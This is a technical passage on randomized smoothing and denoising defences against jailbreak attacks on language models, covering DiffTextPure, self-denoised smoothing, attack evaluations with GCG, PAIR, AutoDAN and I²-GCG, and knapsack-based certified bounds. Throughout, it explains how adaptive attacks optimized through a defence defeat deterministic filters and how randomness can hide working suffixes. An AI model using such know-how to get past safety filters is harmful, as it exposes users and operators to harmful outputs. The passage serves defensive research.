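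The remedy is to repair each copy first. *MaskPure* (2024) fills the blanks with a masked language model before classification. On AG News it reached 93.1% accuracy at 70% masking, compared with 94.5% for RanMASK, so repair looks more like a substitute for RanMASK's training than an improvement on it. In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) mask random tokens and ask the language model itself to fill each gap with a suitable word. The same model then does the task on each completed copy, and a vote over the copies decides the answer. With ten copies, this takes twenty calls per prompt. If more than about 60% of the tokens are masked, the guesses would stray too far from the original, so the method deletes the blanks instead.

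For classification they used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, and masked 5% of the tokens. Its accuracy on SST-2 was 89.0% without a defence, 84.0% with masking alone and 90.0% with repair. Under DeepWordBug, which misspells words, the figures were 52.0%, 52.5% and 64.5%. Nearly all of the gain under attack therefore came from repair. A typical SST-2 sentence has about 20 words, so masking 5% removes only about one word and leaves most misspellings in place. The model may have corrected some of these while rewriting the sentence.

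Ji and colleagues also report higher certified accuracy than with masking alone, by 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News, when an attacker may change 5% of the words. (These must be relative gains, because the test had only 100 texts and absolute differences would be whole percentage points.) But the best masking rates at this budget were 70% and 80%, where the method deletes the mask symbols. The gains therefore show that Alpaca handles a text with missing words better than one full of mask symbols, but they don't measure how well it guesses the missing words.

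The jailbreak tests used Vicuna-1.5-13B and 50 AdvBench behaviours. Ji and colleagues counted a defence as successful only if the model recognized the request as harmful and refused it. A reply such as "I'm having difficulty understanding your question" counted as a failure. Each cell of the table gives three shares at 30% noise: refused, not understood, and the remainder, in which the attack presumably succeeded. "Transferred" prompts had already jailbroken the undefended model. In the last row, PAIR attacked the defended model directly.

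| Attack | SmoothLLM | Masking alone | Masking and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, transferred | 24 / 76 / 0% | 86 / 14 / 0% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| PAIR, transferred | 54 / 24 / 22% | 78 / 8 / 14% | 86 / 0 / 14% |
| PAIR, direct | 50 / 18 / 32% | 66 / 8 / 26% | 68 / 0 / 32% |

At this noise level, repair did not stop more attacks than masking alone, but it let the model understand what it was refusing. At 5% noise, repair did stop more direct PAIR attacks, which succeeded in 36% of cases with repair and 60% without. A confused reply to a harmful request does little damage, but the same noise is applied to ordinary questions, where a confused reply is a failure. These jailbreak tests contained only harmful requests, so they measure the benefit of repair for ordinary questions only indirectly.

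### DiffTextPure

Chen and colleagues call their version DiffTextPure, for "diffuse text and purify". It masks or replaces tokens in the prompt at random, repairs the text and passes it to a chat model or a safety detector, without access to the internals of either. The algorithm printed in the paper makes only one altered copy of the prompt and returns the output for that copy.

In most of their experiments, a discrete diffusion model repairs the prompt. It learns to reverse a process that masks or replaces more and more tokens until nothing is left of the text. The model generates new text by starting from pure noise, but when repairing a prompt it starts at the stage that matches β and runs only the remaining steps. Filling in all the blanks in a single step is a simpler, related method, which the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes as the conceptual forerunner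 of diffusion defences for text.

An ideal repairer would follow Bayes' rule. For a noisy text z, the probability that the original was x₀ satisfies

p(x₀ | z) ∝ p(x₀) · p(z | x₀),

where p(x₀) is how common the candidate text is and p(z|x₀) is the probability that the noise turns it into z. Suppose that z asks how to "hack into" a corporate network, and that the original verb was either "hack" or "log". Under replacement noise with β = 1/4 and 50,257 tokens, "hack" stays unchanged with probability 3/4, while "log" turns into "hack" with probability α, about five in a million. The ideal repairer would keep "hack" unless it considered the other request some 150,000 times more common. If the noise has blanked the verb, however, both candidates explain z equally well and only their frequency matters, so "log" could easily win. Chen and colleagues offer Bayes' rule as an intuition and do not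 claim that real repairers follow it exactly.

They describe two ways repair can defeat an attack. In one example, a GCG suffix follows a request for an anonymous death threat, and the noise damages both. The repairer restores the request because it is ordinary English, but turns the suffix into different gibberish. The model then receives a plain harmful request and refuses it. In the other, the repairer changes "hack into a corporate network" to "log into a corporate network", and the model explains how to log in.

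In black-box tests with β = 0.25 and the diffusion repairer, Vicuna-7B refused 98% of GCG prompts with either masking or replacement, compared with none without a defence. But against an attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliant answers, the defence reduced refusals from 66% to 30% with masking and to 16% with replacement.

Chen and colleagues also tried using chat models to repair the text. With early prompts, the models edited intact words or refused to restore text that looked inappropriate. In the final prompt, they explained that the request may be harmful and that recovering it accurately helps the downstream safety detector. Small models still failed. Vicuna often repeated its instructions, Llama-3 sometimes answered "(no output)", and the average certified radius was zero with either model. Ji and colleagues had more success with a larger Vicuna and a different prompt,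 though they measured refusals rather than certificates for a detector.

GPT-4o worked well as a repairer when masks showed which tokens were missing. With masking at β = 0.1, a Llama-3-8B detector had an average certified radius of 2.76 token substitutions with GPT-4o, compared with 1.82 with the diffusion repairer. Replacement noise doesn't show which tokens were changed, and GPT-4o changed too many words, often turning harmful ones into harmless ones. In the suffix setting with replacement noise at β = 0.25, the average radius was 1.28 with GPT-4o and 6.41 with the diffusion model.

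### When repair changes the request

Changing "hack" to "log" prevents harm when the repaired text goes to a chat model, but it causes a missed detection when the text goes to a detector, which then classifies the request as harmless. The refusal-phrase judge that Chen and colleagues use would also count the chat model's login instructions as a successful attack.

It also means that the user gets an answer to a question they did not ask, possibly without noticing. This matters little if they wanted to break into a network, but repairers favour common phrases in harmless prompts too. If someone asks "which medicines can I not take with warfarin" and the noise blanks "not", a repairer might fill the gap with "also", and the model would then answer nearly the opposite question. A vote over many copies would help, since most copies keep the word when β is below one half, but DiffTextPure uses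 only one copy and so lacks this protection. Neither refusal counts nor certified radii measure this kind of error.

Repair can also restore a harmful meaning that the text no longer has. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens could change in each AdvBench prompt before its harmful meaning might disappear. The average was 2.12, which is less than the certified radius of 2.76 with GPT-4o. They explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context even after the words that made it harmful have changed. The detector would then flag some prompts that are no longer harmful. Their repair prompt may encourage these reconstructions, because its worked example completes a request for a tutorial on making a bomb.

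### Why repair does not invalidate a proof

It may seem that a neural network in the middle of the procedure, with unpredictable behaviour of its own, would ruin any guarantee. It does not, because the proof treats the repair as part of the base function. Write D for the repair step and h for the detector or judged model that follows it. Then

f(z) = h(D(z)) and g(x) = E[h(D(z))].

The bounds for masking and replacement noise use only the probabilities p(z|x) and the fact that f lies between 0 and 1. If D is itself random, f(z) is the average of h over its possible outputs, which also lies between 0 and 1. The guarantee also covers attacks aimed at the repairer. The defender must include the repair when estimating the clean score, and D must take only the noisy text as input. If D also had access to the original prompt, the same z could receive different scores for different prompts, and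 the proof would fail.

In the earlier two-token example, a detector that looks for "lock" gave "pick lock" a score of 3/4. If a repairer completes "pick ___" to "pick lock" and leaves everything else alone, the detector fails only when the noise blanks both tokens, so the score g rises to 15/16. If an attacker replaces "lock" with a synonym that the detector does not look for, repair raises the score from 0 to 3/16, the probability that the noise blanks the synonym but not "pick". The harmless prompt "pick peach" also scores 3/16, for the same reason. At a threshold of 1/2 the detector flags neither prompt, and at a threshold of 1/10 it flags both.

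### How much noise to add

As with SmoothLLM, the noise damages the request as well as the attack. The damage to the request hardly matters when the attack is a long, fragile suffix. At β = 0.1, a 20-token suffix survives intact only 12% of the time, while two key words of the request both survive 81% of the time. But a single substituted word survives exactly as often as any single word of the request, so noise that hides it in half of the copies also hides each key word in half of them.

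For short requests, more noise therefore soon does more harm than good. With masking and the diffusion repairer, the average certified radius of the Llama-3-8B detector falls from 1.82 substitutions at β = 0.1 to 1.44 at 0.25, 0.94 at 0.5 and 0.12 at 0.9. With replacement noise at the same levels, it falls from 1.54 to 1.06, 0.66 and 0.06. Noise as light as β = 0.1 is useful only because the detector's threshold is tiny. RanMASK, by contrast, needs a majority of the votes, so it must hide an altered word in more than half of the copies. This much masking works on AG News because many different words indicate the topic.

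Redundancy has the same effect on jailbreak detection. When Chen and colleagues wrote each AdvBench request twice in a row, the average radius with masking rose to 3.70 at β = 0.1 and 4.20 at β = 0.25, so the heavier noise now worked better. In their suffix setting, the first ten tokens of the prompt receive no noise. The radius in that setting grows with β, from 3.87 at 0.1 to 12.35 at 0.5, and is infinite at β = 1 because nothing the attacker writes after those ten tokens reaches the detector. The detector also misses anything the user writes there, including a sentence that would make the request harmless.

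## What attack tests can and cannot show

Chen and colleagues attacked both the random defences and four deterministic ones, which treat a given prompt the same way every time. One is the perplexity filter. The other three add text to the prompt: examples of refusals (ICD), a safety reminder (Self-reminder), or a string of tokens that the defender has optimized (PAT).

The tests used 50 AdvBench behaviours and three chat models, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The optimized suffixes were 20 tokens long. The tests applied masking and replacement noise at β = 0.25, with the diffusion repairer. Robustness is the share of replies that contain a phrase from the refusal list.

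### Attacks prepared against the undefended model

The table gives black-box robustness on Vicuna, the weakest of the three models. AutoDAN optimizes readable prompts, and I²-GCG is a stronger variant of GCG that Chen and colleagues built for these tests. The in-context attack adds examples of compliant answers to the prompt, and here it uses five.

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | I²-GCG | In-context attack |
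|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4% | 0% | 66% |
| Perplexity filter | 72% | 52% | 98% | 66% |
| ICD | 70% | 96% | 96% | 82% |
| Self-reminder | 60% | 92% | 86% | 50% |
| PAT | 94% | 98% | 86% | 82% |
| Replacement noise | 98% | 94% | 92% | 16% |
| Masking noise | 98% | 94% | 86% | 30% |

Nearly every defence looks good against the optimized attacks. On the two Llama models, masking and replacement noise reached 94% to 100% against all of these attacks. AutoDAN's poor showing is a little surprising, because it writes readable prompts, and such prompts did well against SmoothLLM in other tests. But Chen and colleagues ran AutoDAN for only 100 steps to save memory, and a longer search might have found prompts that better withstand the noise.

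By this measure, both kinds of noise made Vicuna much less safe against the in-context attack. Llama-3's score also fell, from 86% to 69% with masking and 73% with replacement. Those last two figures must come from some other count or an average, because 50 prompts with one reply each can only give even percentages. Llama-2 refused everything with or without noise.

Chen and colleagues explain that smoothing works by pushing strange inputs back towards ordinary text, and that attacks like this one are already long and natural-looking. That would explain why noise doesn't help, but not why it reduces refusals. Perhaps the noise damages the few words that make the request recognizably harmful, while the five examples of compliance are repetitive enough to survive. Some of the lost refusals could also be harmless answers to altered requests, like the login instructions. But damage to the request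 cannot be the whole explanation, because Vicuna still refused 98% of GCG prompts under the same noise. The examples must also make the model more likely to comply with whatever is left of the request. Refusal counts cannot show how many of the extra answers were harmful.

### Attacks prepared against the whole system

In the white-box tests, I²-GCG optimizes its suffix through the complete pipeline, including the defence. This changes the picture completely for the deterministic defences.

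| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The four deterministic defences | 0% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Replacement noise | 82% | 86% | 82% |
| Masking noise | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | 62% | 68% | 64% |

On Llama-3, the perplexity filter was 100% robust against transferred I²-GCG suffixes but 0% robust against suffixes optimized with the filter in place. Across all the deterministic systems, attacks optimized against the defence failed on only one prompt, on Llama-2 with PAT. Chen and colleagues add that these results do not make the four defences useless, since real attackers usually know less than the attacker in these tests.

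The outcome of an attack test depends on the quality of the attack. With a limited search, I²-GCG succeeded on 88.0% of prompts against Llama-3 with the perplexity filter. When the search ignored the filter, success fell to 8.0%. When the search and the final test split the suffix into tokens slightly differently, it fell to 9.3%. Either mistake would have let an evaluator report robustness above 90% for a defence that a longer and correct search broke 99.3% of the time.

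So the figures of 80% to 88% for token noise could mean that the defence works, or that the attack was too weak. Comparing the two sets of tests gives a hint. For Vicuna with masking, robustness against I²-GCG was 86% whether the attacker knew nothing about the defence or had full access and optimized through it. Full access lowered robustness by 10 to 20 percentage points in the other combinations of model and token noise, and by 86 to 98 points for the deterministic defences on Vicuna.

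### Why the high figures are doubtful

Chen and colleagues conclude that the true worst-case robustness with masking must be far below the high measured figure. They argue that twenty tokens are enough to change what a request means, so suffixes that defeat the defence ought to exist. In their example, a request for bomb-making instructions is followed by "do not answer this question". Their detector with masking noise classifies the combined text as safe, and arguably it is.

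But the example is about a detector, and the table counts refusals by chat models. This suffix is not an attack on a chat model, because the model would follow the instruction and refuse. A similar argument does work for chat models if we apply the refusal-phrase judge literally. A suffix that withdraws the request and asks for the capital of France instead would usually get the answer "Paris", which counts as a success for the attacker because it contains no refusal phrase. Noise would garble some of the 20 tokens, but the new question is short enough to ask twice. Suffixes that succeed by the published criterion therefore very probably exist for most of the 50 prompts. I²-GCG would be unlikely to find them because it optimizes for compliance with the original request. This argument doesn't show how many suffixes get *harmful* answers past the noise, which is what a defender wants to know.

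The other part of the argument is that randomness can hide such suffixes from a search. A search improves a suffix by comparing candidates and keeping the better ones. Suppose one candidate gets past the defence on 30% of its random draws and another on 35%. If the attacker tries each once, the better candidate wins 24.5% of comparisons and loses 19.5%, and the rest are ties. The attacker needs about 700 draws of each for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. The limited search against the perplexity filter took about eleven minutes per prompt, and with 700 draws for every candidate it would take more than five days. A real search compares a finer measure than success or failure, so it may need fewer draws. Chen and colleagues found that I²-GCG, which they designed for deterministic defences, did not converge reliably within 1,000 steps against strongly randomized ones.

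The better candidate still succeeds on 35% of draws, even if nobody can run enough trials to find that out. Noisy measurements make the lowest value of g harder to find, but they don't raise it.

Randomness can also provide real protection by breaking fragile suffixes. An attack test cannot separate this effect from randomness making the search harder, because the result is the same whether successful suffixes are lacking or the search fails to find them. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking. Masking scored higher than SmoothLLM, but they think this is more likely because masking adds more randomness, which makes it harder to attack with current methods. The differences between masking and replacement are also only one or two prompts.

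### The same mistake with image classifiers

Research on image classifiers had the same problem some years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. All nine papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers, without proofs. Seven defences relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, which give the attacker's search no useful direction even though successful attacks exist. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

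Several of the broken defences were random. One resized images at random and another randomly switched off parts of the network, and accuracy under attack fell to 0% for both. The attacker knew the distribution of the randomness but not the individual draws, and optimized the average result over many draws. This is fairly easy for images, because the gradient of the average result can be computed by averaging the gradients from each draw. Text is harder, as the failed attempt to average gradients over SmoothLLM's copies showed. The broken image defences are therefore a reason to suspect that the text defences will be broken too, but they don't prove it.

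Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a failed search, one of which is that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) also treats this as strong evidence of obfuscated gradients. On Vicuna with replacement noise, the black-box in-context attack succeeded on 84% of prompts and white-box I²-GCG on only 18%, but this comparison does not count as the warning sign because the attacks have different budgets. The in-context attack adds five long examples, while I²-GCG adds 20 tokens. I²-GCG did equally well with and without access to the masking defence, which is better evidence of a failed search because the budget was the same in both cases.

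Another sign is an attack that fails even when it can change the input without limit. An attack limited to twenty free tokens doesn't meet that condition, but if those tokens can reverse the meaning of a short request, a success rate below 20% is suspicious. A defence that shows none of the five signs may still be broken. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it does not cover every case.

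Researchers can also overestimate how much randomness interferes with a search. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) re-attacked five random image defences that earlier researchers had broken by averaging over draws. They used only one draw per step, with more or smaller steps where necessary, and the attacks still succeeded between 96.1% and 100% of the time. Many small steps already average out a modest amount of noise. Averaging over draws helped only against heavier noise, raising the success rate of one targeted attack from 34.8% to 40.3% under strong Gaussian noise with the same amount of computation. I²-GCG's failure to converge suggests that token noise is of the heavier kind.

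Gao and colleagues' more basic objection is that much of the robustness of random defences comes from the model handling the noise badly. They show this with a toy problem in which each input is a single number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier uses the number's sign to assign the class. The defence adds a random number with mean 1, which blurs the input and shifts it. Retraining corrects for the shift, and a vote over many noisy copies of the input removes the blur. The table gives the results for noise with standard deviation 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5.

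| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, vote over many copies | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last column shows the measure of robustness that Gao and colleagues use. Adding noise raises it but makes the classifier less accurate, with or without an attack. The gain in robustness disappears once retraining and voting have restored the classifier's accuracy. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations to each image. Training the model on transformed images raised its accuracy above 90%, and the attacks then succeeded nearly every time.

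*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes from one of the defences it examines that adding randomness rarely helps a defence that does not rely on randomness in a principled way.

Defences for language models also use voting and repair to keep noise from spoiling ordinary questions. These methods avoid the trade-off only if the system recovers the request but not the attack. Gao and colleagues suggest this as one way forward, with the added variation affecting only adversarial inputs. This is realistic for gibberish suffixes, but a method that restores ordinary questions will tend to restore attacks written in plain language too.

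Gao and colleagues still see two uses for random pre-processing. The first is to hamper attackers who can send only a few queries and know little about the defence. Many real attackers are closer to this description than to the attackers assumed in white-box tests. The second use is randomized smoothing, because its proofs do not depend on how well anyone searches for attacks.

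## The general lower bound from randomized smoothing

The defender can measure the average score g on the original prompt x, but not on every attacked prompt within the budget, and the base function f is too complicated to analyse. Randomized smoothing instead relies on the noise, which the defender chose. For any prompt and any text z, the defender can therefore calculate the exact probability that the noise turns the prompt into z.

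### The worst function with the same clean score

Suppose the clean score p_A is 0.9. Very many functions have this average over the random versions of x. On a particular attacked prompt x_adv, some of them would still score highly and others would score badly. The real f is one of these functions, so its score on x_adv cannot be lower than the lowest score that any of them has there:

g(x_adv) ≥ min Σ_z f′(z) p(z|x_adv).

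The minimum is over all functions f′ that have values between 0 and 1 and satisfy Σ_z f′(z) p(z|x) = p_A. Such a function need not be a neural network or a sensible detector. Allowing all these functions makes the problem much easier, because the minimum then depends on the real model only through its clean score.

Take an example in which the noise can produce only three texts, A, B and C.

| Text | Probability from the clean prompt | Probability from the attacked prompt | Likelihood ratio |
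|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |

The worst function needs a clean score of 0.9 and should have the lowest possible score under attack. Setting f′(A) = 1 is a cheap start, since it adds 0.5 to the clean score and only 0.1 to the attacked one. B is the next cheapest and adds 0.3 to both. That makes 0.8, so 0.1 is still missing. Only C is left, and half of it is enough, so f′(C) = 0.5, which adds 0.3 to the attacked score. The total is

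0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7.

Every function with a clean score of 0.9 therefore scores at least 0.7 on this attacked prompt. With a threshold τ of 1/2, the defence holds against this attack for any model with that clean score.

### Filling a knapsack

In a fractional knapsack problem, someone fills a bag of limited capacity with goods that they can divide, such as rice or flour, and wants the contents to be worth as much as possible. The best method is to start with the goods that have the highest value per kilogram. Chen and colleagues point out that finding the worst function is a problem of this kind. Each text z is an item with weight p(z|x) and cost p(z|x_adv), and f′(z) is the fraction of it that goes into the bag. The total weight must be exactly p_A, and the total cost should be as low as possible. The cost per unit of weight is the likelihood ratio

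r(z) = p(z|x_adv) / p(z|x).

The solution is to add texts in increasing order of r(z) until their total probability under the original input reaches p_A. If adding the whole of the last text would exceed p_A, the solution includes only the fraction needed to reach it. The lower bound is the total probability of the included texts under the perturbed input, with the last text counted by the same fraction.

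Texts that the attacked prompt cannot produce have a ratio of 0, so they add nothing to the attacked score and go in first. Texts that the clean prompt cannot produce have no weight, and the worst function gives them a score of 0 because the clean score does not depend on how f scores them. If the two prompts have no randomized texts in common, the bound is therefore 0 even when the clean score is perfect.

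An exchange argument proves that this order is optimal. Suppose the bag in the example holds all of A, all of C and two thirds of B. Its weight is 0.9, as required, and its cost is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9. Replacing 0.1 of weight from C with 0.1 of weight from B keeps the total weight the same but lowers the cost by 0.1 × (3 − 1) = 0.2, to 0.7.

The general case works the same way. Take two texts z and z′ with r(z) < r(z′), and suppose that f′ leaves some of z out of the bag while some of z′ is in it. Moving a small weight ε from z′ to z changes the cost by

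ε · (r(z) − r(z′)),

which is negative, so f′ was not the worst function. In the worst function, no text can therefore be in the bag, even partly, while a text with a lower ratio is still partly outside it. Only the sorted order satisfies this. (Texts with equal ratios can go in any order, because swapping them does not change the cost.)

### When the answer can only be yes or no

Many detectors return only 0 or 1. The bound of 0.7 is too low for them, because the worst function in the example gives C a score of one half. Over these three texts, a yes-or-no function can only have a clean score of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 or 1. If the defender knows that the clean score is at least 0.9, it must be 1, so the detector flags all three texts and its attacked score is also 1.

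This version is a 0-1 knapsack problem, in which each item is either included or left out. The total weight must now be at least p_A instead of exactly p_A, because the defender only has a statistical estimate of the clean score, and usually no selection of texts has a weight of exactly p_A.

Sorting by ratio no longer works. Suppose three texts have clean probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and attacked probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and the clean probabilities of the chosen texts must sum to at least 0.6. The ratios of attacked to clean probability are 0.2, 1.25 and 4, so the sorted order would take the first two texts, whose attacked probabilities sum to 0.6. The first and third texts also meet the requirement, and their attacked probabilities sum to only 0.5.

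Chen and colleagues solve the 0-1 problem with dynamic programming. The algorithm keeps a table of every total weight that some selection of texts can reach and the lowest cost of reaching it. For each new text, it updates the table by considering every existing weight with and without that text. After the last text, the bound is the lowest cost among all weights of at least p_A.

The method is exact but rarely practical. Under replacement noise, a 12-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,257 has about 10^56 possible randomized texts, and the number of reachable weights can also grow exponentially. The fractional problem has the same number of texts, but one can merge all texts with the same ratio into one item because their order doesn't matter. Merging them in the 0-1 problem would force the whole group in or out together and could give a bound that is too high. All the certificates Chen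 and colleagues report use the fractional method with merged groups.

They usually lose little by this. The fractional solution splits at most one text, and packing that text whole gives a valid yes-or-no function, so the 0-1 bound exceeds the fractional one by at most the probability of that text under attack. That probability was large in the example with three texts, but it is usually very small when the probability is spread over a vast number of texts.

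The 0-1 bound also requires f to always give the same answer for the same z. If a repair model makes random choices, only the fractional bound applies.

### One calculation for all attacks of the same size

The calculation so far covers a single attacked prompt. A certificate must hold for every prompt within the budget, but with the usual kinds of noise, checking each one is unnecessary.

Under replacement noise, the lower bound depends only on how many tokens an attack changes, because the noise treats all positions alike and all words alike. For example, one attack on "tell me how to pick a lock" might change "lock" to "safe", and another might change "tell" to "show". Swapping the first and last positions and renaming the words to match pairs each randomized text from the first attack with one from the second that has the same weight and cost. The two knapsack problems therefore contain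 the same items and have the same solution. Chen and colleagues prove this result for replacement noise and Gaussian noise, and their bound for masking also depends only on the number of changed tokens.

Only the bound has this symmetry. A real detector would probably miss the request more often without "lock" than without "tell". The bound cannot reflect this difference because it is a minimum over all functions, including ones that depend heavily on "tell".

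Smaller attacks also don't need to be checked separately if the noise treats each token independently. We can modify the worst function against d − 1 substitutions so that, before computing its score, it replaces the token at one further position with a fresh noisy version of the original token. Its clean score stays the same, and a change at that position no longer affects it. The modified function is therefore just as bad against d substitutions, so the bound for d cannot be higher than the bound for d − 1.

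Not every combination of noise and budget has this symmetry. For Laplace noise, with the budget measured as the total change across all coordinates, Chen and colleagues calculate the bound for a change to a single coordinate, but note that this does not establish the bound for changes spread over several coordinates.

### In what sense the bound is tight

The knapsack solution is a function with the same clean score as f, and its score under attack equals the bound. If the defender knows only the clean score, f could be this function, so no method can prove a higher bound from that score alone. A higher bound requires knowing more about f, as in the yes-or-no case.

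A real system can score as low as the worst function. In the earlier two-token example, the detector looked only for "lock" and had a clean score of 3/4 on "pick lock". Texts in which "lock" is visible also have a total probability of 3/4, and a prompt with a synonym in place of "lock" can never produce them. They therefore fill the knapsack without adding anything to the bound, which is 0. The detector also scored 0 on the prompt with the synonym. With the repair step, the clean score rose to 15/16. The texts in which "lock" is visible then leave 3/16 to fill with texts in which the last word is blank. Both prompts produce these with equal probability, so the bound is 3/16, which was also the system's score under attack.

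A detector that recognizes many ways of phrasing a request should do much better than this, but the bound doesn't take that ability into account. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that two functions with the same smoothed value at a point have the same worst-case bound. A keyword filter and a detector that responds to a request's meaning would therefore get the same certificate if both had a clean score of 0.95. The bound is tight in the sense that no stronger one follows from the smoothed value alone, and the real system may still be far more robust than the bound.

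### Estimating the clean score

In practice, a cautious estimate from random copies replaces the exact p_A. This is safe only if a lower p_A never gives a higher bound.

To prove this, we multiply all values of the worst function for a clean score of 0.9 by 8/9. The new function has a clean score of 0.8, and its attacked score is also a ninth lower. The minimum attacked score for a clean score of 0.8 is therefore no higher than the minimum for 0.9. In the three-text example, the bound changes with the clean score as follows.

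| Clean score | Lower bound under attack |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 |

The bound rises faster at higher clean scores because the texts that add least to the bound per unit of clean score go into the knapsack first. Between clean scores of 0.8 and 1, each increase of 0.01 raises the bound by 0.03, so an error in the estimated clean score produces an error three times as large in the bound.

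In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) use this relationship to save computation. For each number of edits, they calculate once the clean score at which the bound equals the threshold. They can then find any input's certified radius by comparing its clean score with these precomputed scores. In the example, a threshold of 1/2 requires a clean score of 0.833.

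A cautious estimate usually comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval. Suppose the detector flags k out of n random copies. The lower limit at 99% confidence is the score at which the detector would have a 1% chance of flagging k or more copies. At any lower score, a count that high would be even less likely. With 950,000 of a million copies flagged, the limit is about 0.9495. The method needs a yes-or-no result for each copy, but that result can be random, so the method also works with a repair model that makes random choices.

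If the detector flags all n copies, the limit is 0.01^(1/n). This is 0.955 for 100 copies, 0.99954 for 10,000 and 0.9999954 for a million. No finite sample can prove a clean score of exactly 1, so even a detector that flags everything gets a limited radius under most kinds of noise. Cohen and colleagues found this a serious constraint for images, where certifying a change of four times the noise level at 99.9% confidence would take on the order of 100,000 samples even if the classifier never made a mistake.

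Chen and colleagues recalculated some of their results for smaller samples, keeping the observed success rates fixed. With 10,000 copies per prompt instead of a million, the average certified radius would have fallen from 1.64 to 1.39 substitutions with masking and from 1.63 to 1.37 with replacement. With 100,000 copies, neither average would have changed. Using 100,000 copies would also have reduced the computation, which took about two weeks on eight H800 graphics processors for the full set of certificates.

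### What 99% confidence per prompt means

The 1% is the risk that the random copies were unusually favourable and put the lower limit above the true clean score. If the defender repeated the whole measurement many times on the same prompt, the limit would be correct in at least 99% of the repetitions. When the limit is correct, the bound holds for every attack within the budget. The 1% is therefore not the share of attacks that succeed or the chance that a given attack succeeds.

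"Per prompt" means that each prompt carries this risk separately. If each of 50 limits independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Chen and colleagues say that they do not correct for this. The effect on an average radius is small, because a limit that is slightly too high changes the radius only if it reaches the threshold for the next whole number. Someone who wants 99% confidence in all 50 certificates at once can use a risk of 0.02% for each. For a prompt whose million copies were all flagged, this lowers the limit only from 0.9999954 to 0.9999915.

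The threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ comes from the same type of interval. To set it, Chen and colleagues ran the detector on 100,000 noisy copies of each prompt in a harmless set. When the detector flagged none of a prompt's copies, the upper limit on that prompt's average score was 1 − 0.01^(1/100,000), which equals the threshold.

The certificate guarantees that the exact average g stays at or above the threshold, but a running system has to estimate g from the copies it makes of the incoming prompt. If an attack lowers g to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the system needs about 100,000 copies for a 99% chance that at least one is flagged. DiffTextPure uses a single copy, so it would almost always miss the attack, even though the certificate would still be correct. Cohen and colleagues describe a milder form of this problem for images. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can lower the probability of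 the correct class to just above one half, and a system with limited samples will then often decline to answer.

### The Gaussian case

For images, the defence usually adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and d is the Euclidean distance between the original image x and the attacked image x_adv. The knapsack method also works, with integrals in place of sums.

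Only one direction matters. Draw a line from x to x_adv, and let u be the position of a noisy image along this line, with u = 0 at x and u = d at x_adv. All other directions cancel in the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is

ln r = (d · u) / σ² − d² / (2σ²).

The ratio grows with u, so the knapsack fills from the side facing away from x_adv. For noisy versions of the clean image, u follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) gives a value below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The bag is full when it contains every noisy image with

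u ≤ σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

For noisy versions of the attacked image, the mean of u is d instead of 0. The probability of the same set of images is therefore

p_adv = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

which is the result of Cohen and colleagues. With p_A = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and d = 0.25, the bound is Φ(1.28 − 0.5), or about 0.78. It reaches one half at d = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is 0.64 in this example and is the certified radius for a majority vote.

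The worst function here is a yes-or-no classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the line. Each noisy image has probability zero, so the function needs no fractional values, and the fractional and yes-or-no bounds are equal. Cohen and colleagues show that for a classifier with a flat boundary, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

The Gaussian formula also shows why certificates are easier to get for images than for text. Two bell curves always overlap, and the bound falls gradually as they move apart, so with a threshold of 1/2, a clean score of 0.6 still gives a radius above zero. With token noise, the noised versions of the clean and attacked prompts can overlap so little that, according to Chen and colleagues, even a clean score of 0.9 may give no useful certificate.

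### Where the method comes from

The bound relies on a lemma about statistical tests that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. Here, the test takes a randomized text and classifies it as coming from the clean or the attacked prompt. It must output "clean" with probability p_A when the prompt is clean, and as rarely as possible when the prompt is attacked. By the lemma, the best test uses a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, and this test is the worst function from the knapsack. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the least robust model in the same way, as one that gives the correct label to inputs that are likely around the clean input and unlikely around the attacked one. A certificate is strong when even the best test would often misclassify the text.

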